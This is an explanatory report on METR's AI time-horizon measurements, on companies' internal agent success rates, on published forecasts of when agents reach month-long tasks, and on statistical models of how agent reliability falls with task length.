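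METR tested the effect on working developers more directly in a randomized trial that compared how long experienced open-source developers took with and without AI tools. Models from early 2025 slowed them down by 19%, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes. The best of those models had horizons of around 50 minutes. The slowdown is compatible with those horizons if maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster than METR's baseliners, because a 50-minute task would then take them only about 3 to 10 minutes. Explaining such a task to an AI model and checking its work could easily take longer than doing it.

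In February 2026, METR reported that newer models were speeding developers up instead of slowing them down, but that it could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up, so the raw data probably understated the benefit. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, so the time spent on one task was no longer a measure of how much they were getting done.

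### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update included work that a computer cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

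METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness to its own researchers. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR cannot use its usual curve without a human completion time for each task and a clear line between success and failure.

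In June 2026, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 show poor judgment on an open-ended research task. The model chose bad measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

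### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also check how often agents finish the work that their own researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

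One can fit METR's curve to these figures by treating each band as a single task length, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubles every five months. That pace is close to METR's, but the horizon is far shorter than the work week that METR reports for GPT-6 Astra. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% estimates are less reliable than the 50% ones because they extend the curve far below two hours, where OpenAI's figures begin.

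OpenAI's measure differs somewhat from METR's because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and that mix changed during the year. If they became better at picking suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same models. The figures would understate the progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) could announce an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction and does not require the agent to work alone.

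In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the companies' figures with horizons inferred from benchmarks. At 80% success, he finds that the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimates that the best models available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

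Naam gets the longer horizons in this comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. METR did not measure them. ECI has no unit of human time, so the conversion depends on how ECI scores have corresponded to METR horizons for earlier models.

Naam lists the choice of ECI as one of three objections to his argument. The conversion could well be off for the newest models, but a rough check suggests it did not cause the gap. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about seven hours at 80%, some 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

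Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which involve the best models from any company. It does not explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, for which Naam matched the models.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR knows that people can complete most of its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done. If 10% of requests are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, that cuts its 80% horizon by a little more than half. If 19% are impossible, it has to succeed at almost 99% of the rest, and its horizon becomes about 32 times shorter. Depending on their share, impossible requests could explain almost none of Naam's gap or nearly all of it.

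METR and OpenAI may also base their human times on different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's September definition refers to a skilled researcher. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the work, and such people are 5 to 18 times faster, then 12 minutes on OpenAI's scale would correspond to between 1 hour and 3 hours 36 minutes on METR's. The 33-fold gap would shrink to about two- to sevenfold.

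## What has been forecast from the trend, and how have the forecasts fared?

Forecasters count the doublings between the current horizon and a target, then multiply by the doubling time. The usual target is a working month of 167 hours. A 16-hour horizon, about the longest that METR's early-2026 suite could measure reliably, is 3.4 doublings short of that, which would take about 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 12 if it doubles every 3.6. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is 2.1 doublings short, which would take about 14 months and 7 months at those same rates.

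If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by one doubling time, no matter how far away the target is. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets, because it adds up with each doubling.

Kwa and colleagues made a forecast of this kind for a one-month horizon in the 2025 paper. They chose a month partly because Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month to work could write large software applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries. New employees also take about a month to become useful, so an agent with that horizon might be able to pick up background knowledge on the job.

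Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for month-long software tasks was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though the paper's introduction ends the interval at mid-2031. The central date follows from the trend, since going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025 to 167 hours, about a month of work, takes 7.6 doublings, or a little over four years at 207 days each. The interval allows for noise in the data but assumes that the trend will not change and that the results carry over to real software work. They said most of their uncertainty came from those two assumptions. They also tried the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which moved half of the probability to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in it because it rested on only seven models.

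The faster version has been more accurate. At the old trend's 207 days per doubling, the horizon would have been about 7 hours in November 2026, when METR's figure was roughly 40 hours. METR's estimated task times would have to be nearly six times too long for the old trend to have held. Even if growth returned to the old pace now, the horizon would reach 167 hours around January 2028, before the main forecast's interval begins.

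In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) project the time horizon forward, using the doubling time of 129 days since 2023, to study whether companies might build software instead of buying it. They call the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

### What if each doubling comes faster than the last?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all the doublings is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon would therefore pass every finite length within 40 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, it would grow about a thousandfold in the same period.

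A person who can run a project for several months needs few new skills to run one for several years, so an agent with all of those skills might have an infinite horizon, meaning that the length of a task would not limit it at all. Cotra adds that long projects are easier to divide up than short ones. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and can't usefully be shared, but most software projects that take many months consist of tasks lasting a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size going, with some of them managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

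In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued against an early take-off because a plain exponential was simpler and fitted the data well. He also thought that the skills people use for a week's work are not enough for several months' work, so a take-off should come late, and later for AI than for people. He gave a 10–15% chance that a take-off would halve his expected doubling time before agents could complete month-long tasks with 80% success. According to Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at about 35%.

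Early results favored Greenblatt. The *AI 2027* curve put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5.2, released that December, had an 80% horizon of 55 minutes.

The group's later AI Futures Model forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) this would take. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised two of the inputs. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029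 to mid-2028.

Kokotajlo's median date depends heavily on growth speeding up. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. If every doubling took four months, the horizon would reach a working year in about September 2029, more than a year after his median.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were relying less on horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates. But each method sets only one input of the same model, so the three estimates are less independent than they look. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029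 and Lifland's was January 2030.

A METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in February 2026. Its median forecast was 2032 for 99% automation of AI research and development, a more demanding goal than automating coding.

### Forecasts for late 2026

| Forecast | Made in | 50% horizon expected in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend | March 2025 | about 7 hours |
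| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time | August 2025 | 15–16 hours |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | over 100 hours |
| **METR's measurement** | November 2026 | about 40 hours |

The first two figures come from extending each trend to November 2026, while Cotra's are for the end of the year.

Greenblatt expected progress to feel fairly steady and thought agents would reach a two-week horizon (80 working hours) around the start of 2028. That is one doubling from 40 hours, and at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach it in March 2027. He had also suggested that the fast growth of 2025 might be a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3, with progress since then closer to its historical rate, but the 2026 results make that unlikely.

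Cotra made her first forecast when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of that range.

Opus 4.6's results changed her mind within two months. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She was right about that, but her new guess looks too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the current pace, and only a few weeks of the year remain. The comparison is imperfect because she was forecasting horizons on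 tasks like those in METR's older suite.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of computing budgets, because companies could then no longer expand it so much faster than their total spending. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

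In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their own scenario, finding that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and their August update put it at 70–90%.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI could make doublings come faster by helping to build better AI. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

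METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

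Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The shape of the speed-up is also uncertain. This matters for forecasts because a jump brings a forecast date forward only once, whereas faster growth keeps bringing it forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

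If each AECI point always represented the same proportional increase in the time horizon, a 1.9-fold speed-up would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months, and a 1.4-fold speed-up to just under three. METR's horizons, which cover public models from several companies, show a smaller change, if any. The Anthropic results are therefore a good reason not to assume that the doubling time will stay constant for years, but they are a poor basis for choosing a new one.

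In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

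METR's report influenced these dates more than any other evidence. The 1.7 is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the gain from a 1.9-fold speed-up (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3, in which case the same calculation gives only 1.24. The new dates therefore rest on an estimate that could be far too high.

### How long until agents are reliable?

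METR cannot measure a 99% horizon directly, so forecasters must calculate it from a model of how success falls with task length, and the result varies a lot depending on which model they use.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon T as its half-life. For a task of length t:

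p = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One can think of a task as a chain of steps in which any failure is fatal. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, Ord's model and METR's logistic curve give quite different results at high success rates:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
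| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 9 minutes 30 seconds |
| 99% | 1 minute 44 seconds | 36 seconds |

In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 6.1 doublings behind. If the horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length three and a half to four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay is about 22 months, or 28 with the logistic curve, provided the curve keeps its shape.

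Ord found that his model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Under his model, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was only 18%. Later analyses used a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026), Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task, so an agent that has got through the early steps is less likely to fail at the later ones.

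Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot support that conclusion. For example, half of all tasks might be easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, while the failure rate stays constant within each task. The agent would then succeed at 58% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate across the whole collection would imply 12% at four hours, but the actual figure would be 36%, because nearly all the successes at that length would be on easy tasks. From the averages alone, the agent would seem to become less likely to fail as it works. Even a failure rate that rises within each task can produce such a curve.

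Differences between tasks also make the 80% horizon ambiguous. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss let tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and found that this changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An agent's success rate on tasks of typical difficulty can stay above 80% at fairly long lengths, but its average over all tasks, including unusually hard ones, falls below 80% at much shorter lengths. A company would want the shorter figure unless it chooses only tasks it knows to be ordinary.

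Repeated runs can help tell the explanations apart. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 45% of one-hour tasks, compared with the 34% that would be expected if every task were equally hard. It also succeeds once on 45% of two-hour tasks. The two rates match because, under Zhao's assumptions, a constant failure rate within tasks makes two successes at one length exactly as likely as one success at double that length. If the failure rate rises during a task, two successes are more likely than one at double the length, and if it falls, they are less likely.

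Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five leading models in Time Horizon 1.0, the results suggested a rising rate. In Time Horizon 1.1, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the data. The failure rate could also appear to rise when it doesn't, if human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.
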